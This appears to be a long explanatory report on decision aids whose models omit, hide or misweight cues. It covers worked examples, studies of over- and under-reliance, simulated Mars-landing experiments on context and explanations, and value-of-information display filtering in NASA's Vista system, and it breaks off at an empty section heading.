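# Design remedies for decision aids whose models hide or distort information

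## How a decision aid's model can hide information, and how to tell whether a remedy helps

A decision aid is software that selects information, makes a prediction or recommends an option, and leaves the final decision to a person. Examples include spell-checkers, collision warnings, hospital patient monitors, and software that ranks flight routes, estimates the risk to a child or suggests a diagnosis. Each contains a model, which is a formula or set of rules that turns facts about the situation into advice. The operator is the person who decides with the aid. A cue is any piece of information that helps predict the outcome or judge an option.

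No decision aid's model contains every cue. An operator could in principle supply the missing cues, but the aid often also controls what the operator sees, so the operator can easily miss them too.

A decision aid's model can omit a cue, its display can hide a cue that the model uses, or the model can give weight to a poor cue. Suppose a hotel-booking site sorts hotels by score, and a traveller with an early train wants a quiet room near the station. If the model doesn't include street noise, a hotel opposite a building site may come out on top. If the model uses distance to the station but the results page shows only the score, the price and a photograph, the traveller cannot see that a low price has outweighed a long walk. The model might also reward hotels for the number of photographs their owners upload, which has little to do with how well a guest will sleep.

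A model is misspecified when it doesn't match the world. It may omit a relevant cue, include an irrelevant one, or state a relation wrongly, for instance by treating every metre closer to the station as an improvement when the nearest rooms overlook the tracks. Hiding a cue is a fault of the display, and it can occur even when the model is perfect. Some misspecification is normal. In *When Models Are Wrong*, Orlando reports the economist Simone Cerreia-Vioglio's view that very likely none of the models available to a decision-maker is the true one. In *Model blindness*, Parmar, Illingworth and Thomas (2021) gave that name to the poor decisions people make when they adopt a misspecified model.

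### What one missing cue costs

Suppose that three cues and some chance determine an outcome:

outcome = 0.6 × A + 0.5 × B + 0.4 × C + chance

The cues are independent of one another, and all the quantities except chance are standardised to an average of zero and a standard deviation of one. Each cue therefore explains a share of the variance in the outcome equal to the square of its weight. Together the three cues explain 0.36 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 77% of the variance. A model without C explains 61%, so the unexplained share rises from 23% to 39%, a relative increase of about 70%.

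Omitting C can reverse the advice in a single decision. Suppose the first option has A = 1.0 and B = 0.5, and the second has A = 0.8 and B = 0.4. The model without C scores them 0.85 and 0.68 and recommends the first. If C is −1 for the first and +1 for the second, the full scores are 0.45 and 1.08, so the recommended option is worse by 0.63.

An operator can correct for this only if they can see C and know how much it matters. If the operator adjusts the model's prediction by a weight w times C, the unexplained variance is 0.23 + (0.4 − w)².

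| Weight the operator gives to C | Unexplained variance |
| --- | --- |
| 0 (ignores it) | 0.39 |
| 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 0.4 (the true weight) | 0.23 |
| 0.8 | 0.39 |
| 1.0 | 0.59 |
| −0.4 (reads it the wrong way round) | 0.87 |

An operator who knows the weight roughly can recover most of the loss, but one who uses more than twice the true weight would do better to leave the prediction alone. The row for 0.8 also applies when the model already includes C and the operator, unaware of this, adds it again at its true weight. C then counts twice, and the result is as bad as if nobody had used it. The operator therefore has to know which cues the model includes, as well as the state of the world. If the model includes an irrelevant, independent cue with a weight of 0.3, the cue adds 0.09 to the unexplained variance. The operator can subtract its effect only by seeing the cue, knowing its weight and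 knowing that it is irrelevant.

People do not combine information this way by default. In the online experiments in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants saw an algorithm's predictions while predicting demand for 20 products. They tended to take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they had valuable information that the algorithm lacked, and this raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%. The three-cue example shows why averaging fails. An operator who predicts from C alone and then averages that prediction equally with the two-cue model's halves the weight of every cue, leaving an unexplained variance of 0.42, slightly worse than the model's own 0.39. Adding C to the model's prediction instead reduces it to 0.23.

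When the experimenters told participants which features the algorithm used, error fell by 25%, but this kind of remedy does not always work. *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2022) reports an experiment on prompts about features that were unavailable to the model. The prompts changed how people combined the model's output with those features without necessarily improving their predictions, and the effect varied with people's expertise.

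### Five remedies and the faults they address

Designers have proposed five remedies, each with its own target.

- Context-sensitive filtering, also known as smart filtering, chooses which information to show, dim or remove by its relevance to the present situation, and its target is the crowded display on which irrelevant facts bury the useful cue.
- A what-if tool lets the operator change an input or a plan and see what the model then predicts, which can expose a relation that the model states wrongly.
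- An influence diagram, a graph of decisions, uncertain quantities and outcomes with arrows for what affects or informs what, lets the operator check which cues the model contains and which are missing.
- On-request access hides information by default and shows it when the operator asks, so that a simple display need not cost the operator a cue for good.
- Disclosure is a statement to the operator of what the model omits, assumes or gets wrong, and it addresses the cue that never entered the model.

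None of the five remedies supplies the value of an omitted cue. On the hotel site, a note that scores ignore noise helps only travellers who can find out about the noise elsewhere, and a what-if tool has no slider for a quantity missing from the model. Filtering can also create the fault it is meant to fix, because it depends on a judgement of relevance that may be wrong. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026), a theoretical paper on algorithms that show a decision-maker only some features, adds that people may read meaning into why a particular feature was shown, and that algorithms that allow for this may confuse people who don't read meaning into the selection.

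### Four measures of success

Whether a remedy helps depends on the operator's accuracy when the model is right and when it is wrong, the time and workload involved, and how the operator's confidence compares with that accuracy. Overall accuracy can hide the difference between cases where the model is right and cases where it is wrong. Here are two invented designs for the same aid, which advises on a choice between two options and is right 80% of the time.

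| | Design A | Design B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Operator's accuracy when the aid is right | 95% | 85% |
| Operator's accuracy when the aid is wrong | 10% | 50% |
| Overall accuracy | 78% | 78% |
| Agreement with the aid | 94% | 78% |

Operators of design A follow the aid's advice in nine out of ten cases where it is wrong, which is over-reliance. Operators of design B catch half of the aid's errors but reject more of its good advice, which is under-reliance. Which design is preferable depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and how often the aid errs in service. If conditions drift away from those the model describes and the aid's accuracy drops to 70%, operators make the correct decision 69.5% of the time with design A and 74.5% with design B.

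Measuring agreement with the aid would favour design A in both situations. An operator who accepts everything scores 100%, even when the model is misspecified and that agreement is the failure. The measure is still common. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which eight reported how often people agreed with the aid and eight reported how often they switched to its answer. Neither figure accounts for whether the advice was correct. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) similarly separates how likely people are to follow a recommendation from how well they tell one situation from another. A remedy that only makes operators more suspicious changes the first but not the second.

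Agreement is also ambiguous because the person may have already reached the aid's answer alone. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that reliance can't be inferred from such cases. Most experimenters therefore ask for a judgement both before and after showing the advice, as in 20 of the 22 experiments in the review. They often count over-reliance only where a person abandons a correct first answer. The broader definition used here also includes cases where the operator would have been wrong anyway, and it can apply to aids that show their advice from the start.

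The term "over-reliance" describes operators' behaviour without explaining it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009), in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?*, studied software that marks suspicious areas on breast X-rays for clinicians, who then decide whether to recall the patient. The software reduced errors by some readers on some cases and increased errors by others. The harm could occur even among readers who said they mistrusted the software, which complacency could not explain. The researchers describe other ways a reader might miss a cancer. False marks use up time and attention, and a reader who has learned that the software rarely misses a tumour may reasonably search unmarked areas less closely. Measures of operators' accuracy when the model is wrong therefore have to cover both errors of commission, in which the operator acts on bad advice, and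 errors of omission, in which the operator fails to act because no warning came.

Tests of a remedy should measure time and workload, because a remedy can use up the attention it was meant to free. Alberdi and colleagues give the example of a rule requiring operators to record a provisional decision before they see the aid's prompts. The rule might stop them from neglecting the raw data, or it might add to the time pressure that caused the neglect.

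Confidence ratings are informative only when compared with accuracy. An operator who averages 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time is overconfident, and a remedy that raises confidence without improving accuracy may discourage checking. Raees and Papangelis found confidence ratings in eight of their 22 experiments and mental-demand ratings in five, and they caution that such subjective ratings do not show whether people relied on the aid appropriately.

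Whether an operator can fairly be blamed for a bad decision depends on the information they had. In *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2025) argue that researchers may call a decision flawed only if they gave the participant enough information to identify the best choice. Someone who carries an umbrella because rain was forecast has not erred if the day stays dry. Of 39 studies that drew conclusions about flaws in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in at least one condition. If an operator makes a bad decision by following a misspecified model and has no access to the missing cue, the fault lies in the design. The case is different when the operator can see the evidence on the screen. In experiments summarised by Alberdi and colleagues, the psychologist Linda Skitka and her co-workers told participants in a simulated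 monitoring task that the automated aid was not completely reliable but all the other instruments were. Many still followed the aid when the instruments contradicted it.

### When a fallible aid leaves its user worse off

The case for judging decision aids by what happens when they err goes back at least to *When Should a Decision Maker Ignore the Advice of a Decision Aid?* (Lehner, Mullin and Cohen, 1989). In its example, an aid is right 70% of the time and a user working alone is right 60% of the time. The user considers each piece of advice and accepts half of it, but cannot tell good advice from bad. After rejecting advice, the user has less time left for the problem, and their accuracy falls to 40%. The combined accuracy is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, lower than that of either the aid or the user alone.

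The drop below the user's own 60% depends on the assumed loss of time. Without that loss, the result would be 65%, which is still below the aid's 70%, and it would stay below 70% at any rate of indiscriminate acceptance short of 100%. Yet the user and the aid could do far better together, because at least one of them is right in 88% of cases if their errors are independent.

Users can realize that potential if they can tell when the aid is likely to be wrong. Lehner and colleagues suppose that a user accepts 70% of the correct advice and only 30% of the incorrect advice. The user's accuracy then rises to 66%, which is better than working unaided but worse than accepting all the advice. By their formula, the user would have to accept about 78% of correct advice and reject about 78% of incorrect advice to be more accurate than the aid. It can also help if users can tell when they themselves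 are likely to fail. A user who correctly predicts his or her own success or failure 70% of the time, loses no time in doing so, and turns to the aid only when expecting to fail reaches 74% accuracy.

Lehner and colleagues argue that designers should not assume, without strong reasons, that people accept good advice more often than bad. That would mean the weaker problem-solver can judge the stronger one's advice before working on the problem. Their caution seems right as a default, but the three-cue example shows an exception. An operator who is less accurate overall may still know that C is extreme today and that the model does not contain it.

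A simpler example, constructed for this report, shows how often a person must choose correctly when they disagree with an aid. Suppose the aid is right 80% of the time and the person 70%, their errors are independent, and there are two options. Both are right in 56% of cases and both wrong in 6%. They disagree in the other 38%, with the aid right in 24% of all cases and the person in 14%. To beat the aid alone, the person must choose the correct answer in more than 24/38, or 63%, of the disagreements. Tossing a coin in each disagreement gives 75% accuracy overall, better than the person alone but worse than the aid alone. Choosing correctly in every disagreement gives 94%, because in the other 6% of cases both give the same wrong answer and nothing prompts the person to reconsider.

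People and models often draw on the same facts, so it is generous to assume that their errors are independent. Suppose both are wrong in 15% of cases instead of 6%, with their separate accuracies unchanged. They then disagree in only 20% of cases, the person must pick the right side in more than 75% of those, and the highest accuracy they can reach together falls to 85%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) identifies two main forces that decide whether assistance helps, one of which is the information an AI system adds to what the person already has.

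In experiments, people with AI do better on average than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two is better alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 420 papers on generative AI, systems that produce text, images or other content. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations and fell 0.35 short of the better of the two alone, though only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons could test the second result. That analysis excluded simpler predictive models, which make up most of the aids discussed here. The same researchers' 2024 analysis of 106 experiments, mainly on older kinds of AI, is closer to the subject and found the same pattern, with figures of 0.64 and 0.23. In those experiments, people with AI beat the better of the two by 0.46 when the person was stronger alone and fell short of it by 0.54 when the AI was, according to *Faster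 AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026).

Nikhil Agarwal and three co-authors found that radiologists gave an AI's information too little weight relative to their own and ignored the overlap between the two (working paper abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration*, 2023). The researchers concluded that, unless these mistakes can be corrected, it is better to assign each case either to a radiologist or to the AI, and only rarely to a radiologist with AI assistance.

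## A route recommender and a Mars-landing aid with hidden faults

Parmar and colleagues trace model blindness to the aid's control over information. In their framework, an aid degrades performance by filtering out relevant information and presenting irrelevant information. They meant the framework to help people assess an aid's limits before installing it in fields such as emergency management and military command, where bad decisions have serious consequences. They used simulations to show how model blindness affects performance, which they classed as model-limited, strategy-limited or context-limited.

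These terms can be read as naming what keeps the operator from making a better decision. In the earlier three-cue example, the model limits an operator who adopts the two-cue prediction, and the strategy limits one who can see the third cue, C, but averages it with that prediction instead of adding it. Chance is part of the situation, as would be a cue that nobody on duty could observe. The distinction matters when choosing a remedy, because telling operators that the model omits C does little for those who already know this but combine the information badly.

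Misspecification also tends to harm choices less than predictions, which makes model blindness harder to detect in an experiment. Suppose an operator repeatedly chooses between two options by their two-cue scores, and the cues and chance are normally distributed. The difference between the options' two-cue scores correlates with the difference between their three-cue scores at √(0.61/0.77) = 0.89. Two such quantities with correlation ρ have the same sign with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π, which here is 85%, so the wrong option scores higher under the incomplete model in only 15% of pairs. Because chance also affects outcomes, the two models differ even less in how often they lead to the better result. The higher-scoring option has the better actual outcome in 79% of pairs under the two-cue model and in 84% under the full one. Over 20 choices, an operator completely blind to C would make about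 one fewer correct choice, a difference that a small experiment could easily miss.

### Learning a route recommender's limits from feedback

Parmar and Thomas (2023) tested the idea with a simulated route recommender. They misspecified its model at two levels, then tested the same system with an explanation added. They found little support for the expected fall in performance and attributed this to participants learning the model's limits from feedback and explanations.

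The result counts against the simplest version of the framework, in which a misspecified model is enough to make decisions worse. It is consistent with a weaker version, in which the model harms only operators who cannot discover its faults. The weaker version is more plausible but harder to refute, since after any null result one can say that the operators must have discovered the faults. Testing it requires stating beforehand how much feedback operators need to discover a given fault.

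A rough calculation can illustrate such a statement. Suppose a recommender ignores roadworks that add 10 minutes to a journey, and that journey times otherwise vary with a standard deviation of 10 minutes. An operator compares journeys with and without roadworks. After eight of each, the standard error of the difference is √(100/8 + 100/8) = 5 minutes, so the 10-minute delay is twice its standard error. If roadworks affect only one journey in ten, the operator needs about 50 journeys in total for the same level of evidence. Halving the delay to 5 minutes roughly quadruples the number of journeys needed in either case.

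All of this assumes that the operator already suspects roadworks. One who doesn't must search through the weather, the time of day, the driver and everything else that might explain a slow journey. An explanation could shorten the search by telling operators that the recommender uses only distance and speed limits, so they at least know the missing cue is something else. This may be why feedback and explanations together are a stronger remedy than either alone, though showing it would require an experiment that varied the two separately.

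People at work often get less feedback than one outcome per decision. A driver who takes the recommended route learns how long it took, but not how long the alternative would have taken. If the recommender displays a predicted time, a repeated gap between prediction and result can still reveal the fault. If it displays only a ranking, the driver may follow bad advice for years without any sign of the fault.

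Delayed results also expose more decisions to a fault. An operator who makes 20 decisions a day and learns each result 30 days later will make 600 decisions before the first result arrives, and a fault present from the first day could affect all of them. By then the operator may have forgotten what the screen showed, or the developer may have updated the model. The route experiment is therefore reassuring mainly for work with quick, visible results. It gives much less reason to expect operators to find faults in an aid for rare emergencies, where each person may see only a few cases.

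### Simulated Mars landings with and without context

Operators without feedback on their decisions need some other way to notice a fault. One option is to show them the circumstances in which the aid is making its recommendation, which Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023) call contextual information in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*. They argue that an aid usually gathers and interprets the facts, while the operator serves as a safety check but sees only the end of the process. An operator who has not assessed the situation has little basis for questioning a recommendation, and so tends to accept it. Showing context requires no access to the aid's algorithm, so designers can do this even when the algorithm is secret or too complicated to explain.

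In the Mars-landing experiment, participants played the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars and decided whether to land a probe along a proposed trajectory or abort. Each simulated landing had up to three stages.

1. Participants in the context conditions saw three screens, showing the positions of navigation satellites, the locations of dust storms and the angle at which the probe would enter the atmosphere. Some only viewed the screens. Others also had to answer a multiple-choice question about each, such as which satellite was closest to Mars. Both then judged whether conditions were safe or risky and saw the aid's own assessment, which was always correct. Participants without context skipped this stage.
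2. Everyone saw six charts of the trajectory, covering speed, heating rate, total heat, acceleration, position and landing confidence, with shading for safe, risky and dangerous values. In half of the groups, participants also had to mark each chart as good, bad or maybe.
3. Everyone made a provisional decision, saw the aid's recommendation and then made a final decision, with no time limit.

The researchers ran the experiment in two phases, each with 90 online participants divided among six groups. The aid was always right in the first phase. In the second it was right 60% of the time, failing under particular weather conditions that participants had to discover. The "AI" was a script with a fixed response for every scenario. Each participant completed six practice rounds with feedback on whether their decisions were correct, then ten landings that counted, without feedback.

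| | Aid right in 100% of cases | Aid right in 60% of cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provisional agreement with the aid, no context | 60–85% | 60–75% |
| Provisional agreement with the aid, context shown | 80–95% | 55–70% |
| Effect of context on provisional agreement | p = 0.0001 | p = 0.21 |
| Effect of context on final agreement, all cases | Not significant | p = 0.08 |
| Effect of context on final agreement when the aid was wrong | No such cases | p = 0.0006 |

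In the first phase, the aid was always right, so agreeing with it meant being right. Context made participants better at judging the landings before they saw any advice. It made no significant difference to their final decisions, which matched the aid's about 90% of the time in every condition. Participants without context changed their minds more often after seeing the recommendation, and they were right to do so. An evaluation that ended with this phase would have found that using context took more effort and left final accuracy about the same.

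In the second phase, context significantly reduced participants' final agreement with the aid when it was wrong (F = 8.1, p = 0.0006). Agreement with wrong advice fell towards 40%, while agreement with right advice rose towards 100%, so context did more than make participants distrust the aid in general. But they still followed about four in ten of its wrong recommendations, even after assessing the conditions and recording their own decisions.

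The effect nearly disappears when agreement is pooled over right and wrong advice. The following figures are illustrative, chosen to roughly match the results of this experiment and its follow-up.

| | Without context | With context |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follows the aid when it is right | 90% | 95% |
| Follows the aid when it is wrong | 60% | 40% |
| Correct final decisions | 70% | 81% |
| Overall agreement with the aid | 78% | 73% |

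Accuracy rises by 11 percentage points while overall agreement falls by only 5, because the two changes in agreement partly cancel out. Overall agreement of 60% is a poor target for an aid that is right 60% of the time, though Srivastava and colleagues treat it as the ideal. An operator who accepted 60% of the recommendations at random would meet that target and be right in only 52% of cases.

The result for wrong advice is strong evidence about a small set of failures. All participants saw the same scenarios in varying order, with only four wrong recommendations. The statistical analysis accounted for differences between participants but not between scenarios, so the p-value is a guide to how other people would respond to these four failures, but a poor guide to how anyone would respond to different ones. The researchers also designed the errors so that novices could detect them, and all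 the errors were on the risky side. Participants might have found it harder to catch an aid that was sometimes too cautious.

The aid always assessed the conditions correctly, and the researchers deliberately showed participants the information it used. Its model therefore included the weather, but was misspecified because it got a relation wrong somewhere between the weather and the recommendation. Participants without context had a second problem, since their display hid the one cue they needed to know when to be suspicious. Showing context fixed the display, which helped people catch the faulty relation. This remedy would not have been available if dust storms had been missing from both the model and the screens.

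The context conditions also combined several kinds of help. Participants received the facts, had to judge them, and then saw a correct assessment of them. If the aid failed in weather it had just classed as risky, its recommendation to land would have contradicted its own assessment, giving participants a conspicuous warning. An aid with a worse model of the weather would not provide that warning. The experiment cannot separate the effect of this warning from the benefit of seeing the weather.

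The experiment also doesn't show that context has to come before the advice, because no group saw the same context after the recommendation. Srivastava and colleagues nevertheless present the remedy as a matter of the order of information. Every group, including the one without context, recorded a provisional decision first, so the experiment tested adding context to a procedure that already made people think before seeing the advice. In a workplace where the recommendation appears at once, the benefit could be larger, because operators start with less protection, or smaller, if they glance at the recommendation and skip the rest.

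### Weighing the extra effort against the errors prevented

In the second phase, participants who had context reported more mental demand (F = 6.5, p ≈ 0.002) and more effort (F = 3.6, p ≈ 0.03). These p-values assume the same degrees of freedom as the main analyses. Frustration and people's ratings of their own performance did not change significantly. Answering questions about the charts was separate, extra work, and it had no significant effect on final agreement in either phase.

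Context had no significant effect on participants' trust in the aid's capabilities (p = 0.48), even in the phase where the aid was wrong in four cases out of ten. Srivastava and colleagues' data therefore don't support their further claim that context accurately calibrated trust. Participants changed what they did with wrong advice without reporting a clear change in trust. The researchers suggest that participants' short time with the aid may have limited the trust results.

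Whether context is worth the effort of studying it depends mostly on how often the aid errs. Suppose that context makes operators 20 percentage points less likely to follow wrong advice and no less likely to follow right advice. With an aid that is right 60% of the time, operators would follow wrong advice in 8 fewer decisions per 100. With an aid that is right 95% of the time, they would do so in only one fewer, and they would have to study the context in all 100 cases. That may be worthwhile if the one error would crash a spacecraft. For most routine decisions it probably isn't, and a designer would do better to show context only where the aid is likely to fail, if those cases can be identified.

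The saving might be even smaller, because operators who rarely meet an error have less reason to look for one. The researchers chose 60% because it lies below 70%, which they describe as the standard threshold at which poorly performing automation begins to affect people. But operators might reasonably ignore an aid that bad. In the first phase, participants without context were right in 60% to 85% of cases before they saw any advice. If the landings in the second phase were equally hard, these participants could have done about as well as the aid, or better, on their own.

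This makes the experiment an unusual test of model blindness. It shows clearly that people without context followed wrong advice more often, but not that they did worse with the aid than they would have done without one. Nobody made final decisions without an aid, and the paper gives no accuracy figures for the provisional decisions in the second phase. Most aids in service are used because they outperform their operators on average. The operator then has to pick out the few cases where the aid is wrong, and calculations by Lehner and colleagues showed that rejecting even a little of the advice indiscriminately can cancel the benefit.

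### Context compared with a one-sentence explanation

The more common remedy for an opaque aid is to have it explain its recommendations. Srivastava and Feigh (2024), in *Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance*, compared explanations with task context using the same Mars task. They objected that a simplified account of a complex model may misdescribe it, and that small changes in the inputs can produce quite different explanations for similar cases. Explanations also come after the recommendation, so the operator has to work backwards from the answer to the situation. Context avoids these problems and would let a developer keep an algorithm confidential. An intermediate experiment had found that performance and trust held up whether the context was more abstract or more detailed.

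The comparison covered 180 participants in four conditions: no support, context, an explanation, or both. The aid was right in 60% of cases in every condition. The explanation was a single sentence, shown in a text box with the recommendation, that cited two or three of the six charts as the reason for it. It always justified the recommendation, but the cited charts supported the recommendation only when the aid was right. When the aid was wrong, they were ambiguous or contradicted it.

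Participants with no support made the correct final decision in about 70% of cases, and those with any of the three kinds of support did so in about 80%. Each kind differed significantly from no support, but the three did not differ significantly from one another. Giving people both context and an explanation brought no clear gain over giving them either alone. As in the earlier experiment, the improvement did not show up in overall agreement with the aid, which did not differ significantly between conditions (p = 0.11).

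Srivastava and Feigh do report one difference between the remedies. Participants who received only an explanation switched to the aid's answer slightly more often than those who had context, and they conclude that context protects better against over-reliance. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. Their significance test compares all four conditions at once, so it cannot show that explanations and context differ. The paper also gives a p-value below 0.0001 for this test, but the reported F of 3.47, with 3 and 172 degrees of freedom, corresponds to about 0.02. Switching to the aid's answer is a mistake only when that answer is wrong. Since both groups were equally accurate, some of the extra switching after explanations may well have been towards correct advice.

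The conditions were also not fully comparable, because the data for the groups with no support and with context came from the earlier experiments. Participants were therefore not randomly assigned between those groups and the new ones. Differences between the batches of online participants could have hidden a real difference between the remedies or created a false one.

Marking each chart as "good", "bad" or "maybe" had a significant effect on accuracy in this analysis (p = 0.014), although the text of the paper mentions only the effect of the support. Marking also took most of the additional time. The paper reports an average time without support of roughly 3 seconds per landing, which is hard to reconcile with a decision based on six charts. If the figure is right, many participants barely looked at the evidence, and part of the benefit of every remedy may have come from slowing them down.

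That possibility would help explain why accuracy rose by about 10 percentage points even though the explanations drew only on charts that participants could already see and supplied no new facts about the landing. Besides slowing people down, the sentence may have directed their attention to the right charts. When the aid was wrong, the sentence pointed to charts that did not support the recommendation, so anyone who checked them had a good reason to object.

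An omitted cue would not become apparent in this way. Suppose a route recommender has no data on weight limits and sends a heavy lorry over a weak bridge. Its explanation might be that the route is the shortest and that traffic is light. Both statements are true and support the recommendation, so checking them will reassure a dispatcher. The explanation helps only a dispatcher who notices that it doesn't mention bridges. A map showing weight limits would help more, even if the recommender didn't use them. Srivastava and Feigh define context broadly enough to include such a map. Information that the aid doesn't use is the more promising remedy for an omitted cue, but their experiments tested only information that it was already using.

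### Explanations that raise agreement with good and bad advice alike

Designers also add explanations to persuade people to use an aid. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) notes that people resist using models in their decisions, partly because they may feel they do not understand what information a model uses and how. An explanation can remove that obstacle, so that a hesitant operator benefits from good advice they would otherwise have rejected. But it can also reassure the operator when the model is wrong.

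A short formula shows why ordinary testing may not reveal this. Suppose an aid advises on a choice between two options and is right with probability p, and an explanation raises agreement with the aid by d, whether or not the advice is correct. Accuracy rises by d × p from cases where the aid is right and falls by d × (1 − p) from cases where it is wrong, a net change of d × (2p − 1). If agreement rises by 10 percentage points, accuracy changes as follows.

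| Aid's accuracy | Change in the operator's accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 95% | +9 points |
| 60% | +2 points |
| 50% | 0 |
| 40% | −2 points |
| 0% | −10 points |

A developer who tests this explanation under normal conditions, when the aid is right 95% of the time, will find a large improvement, but the overall figure will not show that operators have become worse at catching errors. The last row is more realistic than it looks, because a misspecified model often fails in a cluster of similar cases. The Mars aid was right 60% of the time overall, but it was always wrong in the weather that triggered its fault.

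## Context-sensitive filtering in Space Shuttle monitoring and Navy air defence

A filter affects a decision earlier than an explanation does, because it determines which facts the operator sees before deciding. The flight engineers who monitored the Space Shuttle's propulsion systems from NASA's Mission Control Center in Houston had good reason to want a filter. Their main screen was crowded with engine data, and they could call up more screens showing trends if something looked wrong. If a fault occurred during a burn, when the engines fire to change the Shuttle's speed or orbit, they could have little time to read any of the data. Continuing the burn with a faulty engine could destroy the engine or the whole Shuttle, while stopping early could force the crew to ditch in the ocean or miss a chance to re-enter the atmosphere.

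*Display of Information for Time-Critical Decision Making* (Horvitz and Barry, 1995) describes Vista, a decision aid for engineers monitoring the Space Shuttle. Vista calculated the probability of each fault using Bayesian networks, models that link possible faults to the readings they tend to produce. When the probability of a fault passed a small threshold, Vista listed the possible faults in order of likelihood. It also ranked possible actions by expected utility, the average value of an action's outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

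Vista also controlled the amount of detail on the screen. Each engine system had its own panel, which could expand from a short summary to a full set of readings when the model detected a problem in that system. The designers had also chosen a preferred level of detail for each phase of flight. The panels stayed in the same places so engineers didn't have to search for them, and engineers could still open any information manually.

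The second version, Vista-II, went into service in 1993. Horvitz and Barry report that the flexible display worked well and that experts and trainees were enthusiastic, but they don't compare engineers' decisions with and without it. They later developed formulas for valuing individual readings and built one into a prototype of the next version to highlight important readings in colour, but they had not yet validated it.

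### Calculating what a reading is worth

Vista already had the readings, so it could display another one without collecting more data. But the operator needed time to read it, and an engine fault can get worse by the second. Horvitz and Barry's method compares the improvement in the operator's decision with the harm from that delay. It uses the following notation.

- A_i is an action, such as shutting down an engine, and H_j is a possible state of the system, such as a particular fault.
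- u(A_i, H_j, t) is the utility of taking that action in that state after a delay t.
- **E**, in bold, is all the evidence the computer has. E is the part on the screen, and e is something the display could add.
- p(H_j | E, ξ) is the probability of a state given the evidence E and background knowledge ξ.
- t(E) is the time the operator needs to review E.

The simpler measure is the expected value of revealed information, or EVRI. It assumes that the operator is an expert who reasons exactly as the full model would from whatever is on the screen. Horvitz and Barry call the full model the "gold standard". The expert's choice, A^D∗(E), is the action with the highest expected utility given only the displayed evidence. The software then works out how good that choice is using all the evidence:

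eu[A^D∗(E)] = Σ_j u[A^D∗(E), H_j] p(H_j | **E**, ξ)

The value of revealing e is the improvement it brings:

EVRI(e, E, **E**) = eu[A^D∗(E + e)] − eu[A^D∗(E)]

If a reading e doesn't change the expert's choice, its value is zero. The net version, NEVRI, also includes the delays t(E) and t(E + e) in the utilities, so such a reading has a negative value whenever delay reduces utility.

Real operators may not reason like the full model. The expected value of displayed information, or EVDI, therefore replaces the expert's choice with the probability that a particular kind of user will take each action:

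EVDI(e, E, **E**) = Σ_i p(A_i | E, e, ξ) Σ_j u[A_i, H_j, t(E + e)] p(H_j | **E**, ξ) − Σ_i p(A_i | E, ξ) Σ_j u[A_i, H_j, t(E)] p(H_j | **E**, ξ)

The first half is the expected utility with e on the screen, and the second half is the expected utility without it. The user's beliefs affect only the probabilities of the actions. The system always takes the probabilities of the faults from its own model and uses them to evaluate whether the user's likely action is good.

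To estimate what users would believe, Horvitz and Barry asked trainers of propulsion engineers to take the full network and remove the distinctions and connections that trainees didn't yet know. The trainers then adjusted the remaining probabilities. Predicting users' actions from their beliefs was harder. One approach assumed that users choose the action that seems best to them, while a more cautious one assumed only that the better an action seems, the more likely users are to choose it.

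### A worked example with one hidden reading

Suppose an engine is in mid-burn. The system's probability of a fault, based on all the readings, is 0.3. One of those readings is not on the screen, and without it the user's probability is 0.05. Continuing the burn leads to a loss of 100 if there is a fault and no loss if there isn't, while shutting down leads to a loss of 10 either way.

By the user's probability, the expected loss from continuing is 0.05 × 100 = 5. This is less than the loss of 10 from shutting the engine down, so the user continues. By the system's probability, the expected loss from continuing is 0.3 × 100 = 30. If the reading raises the user's probability to 0.3, the user shuts the engine down, for a loss of 10. The net benefit of showing the reading is therefore 20 minus the loss from the delay.

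The user's choice changes when the estimated probability of a fault reaches 0.1. A reading that raises the estimate from 0.05 to 0.11 is therefore worth as much as one that raises it to 0.9, and a reading that raises it only to 0.09 is worth nothing. Valuing readings this way makes sense for one urgent decision, the case Horvitz and Barry model. In longer monitoring tasks it undervalues early signs of trouble, because an engineer who thinks a fault is slightly more likely may watch the engine more closely.

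The calculation also works when the user is less predictable. If the user continues in 90% of cases without the reading and in 20% with it, the expected loss falls from 0.9 × 30 + 0.1 × 10 = 28 to 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14. The reading is then worth 14, before subtracting the loss from delay.

Now suppose each extra second of burning with a fault adds 5 to the damage, so the expected damage from delay is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 per second. If a reading takes a second and a half to review, showing the crucial one alone is worth 20 − 2.25 = 17.75. Showing it among nine irrelevant readings takes 15 seconds and is worth 20 − 22.5 = −2.5, so unless the other nine are filtered out, the user would do better with no readings at all.

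The same reading can be worth different amounts to different users. An expert might infer a fault probability of 0.15 from the other readings on the screen and shut down without seeing the hidden reading. The hidden reading's EVRI would then be zero for the expert, although showing it to the trainee in the example would be worth 20. Horvitz and Barry considered EVRI more suitable for live Shuttle monitoring, where only experts made decisions, and saw EVDI as promising mainly for training.

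Finding the best possible display would mean comparing every combination of readings, and 30 readings have more than a billion combinations. Horvitz and Barry suggest shortcuts, such as valuing groups of data together or considering what would happen if each reading alone were hidden. The second shortcut can miss important evidence. When two gauges show the same dangerous fall in pressure, hiding just one would not affect the operator, so each has a value of zero and the display highlights neither. Considering what would happen if both were hidden would solve this, but it would require more computation.

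### When the filter's model lacks a cue

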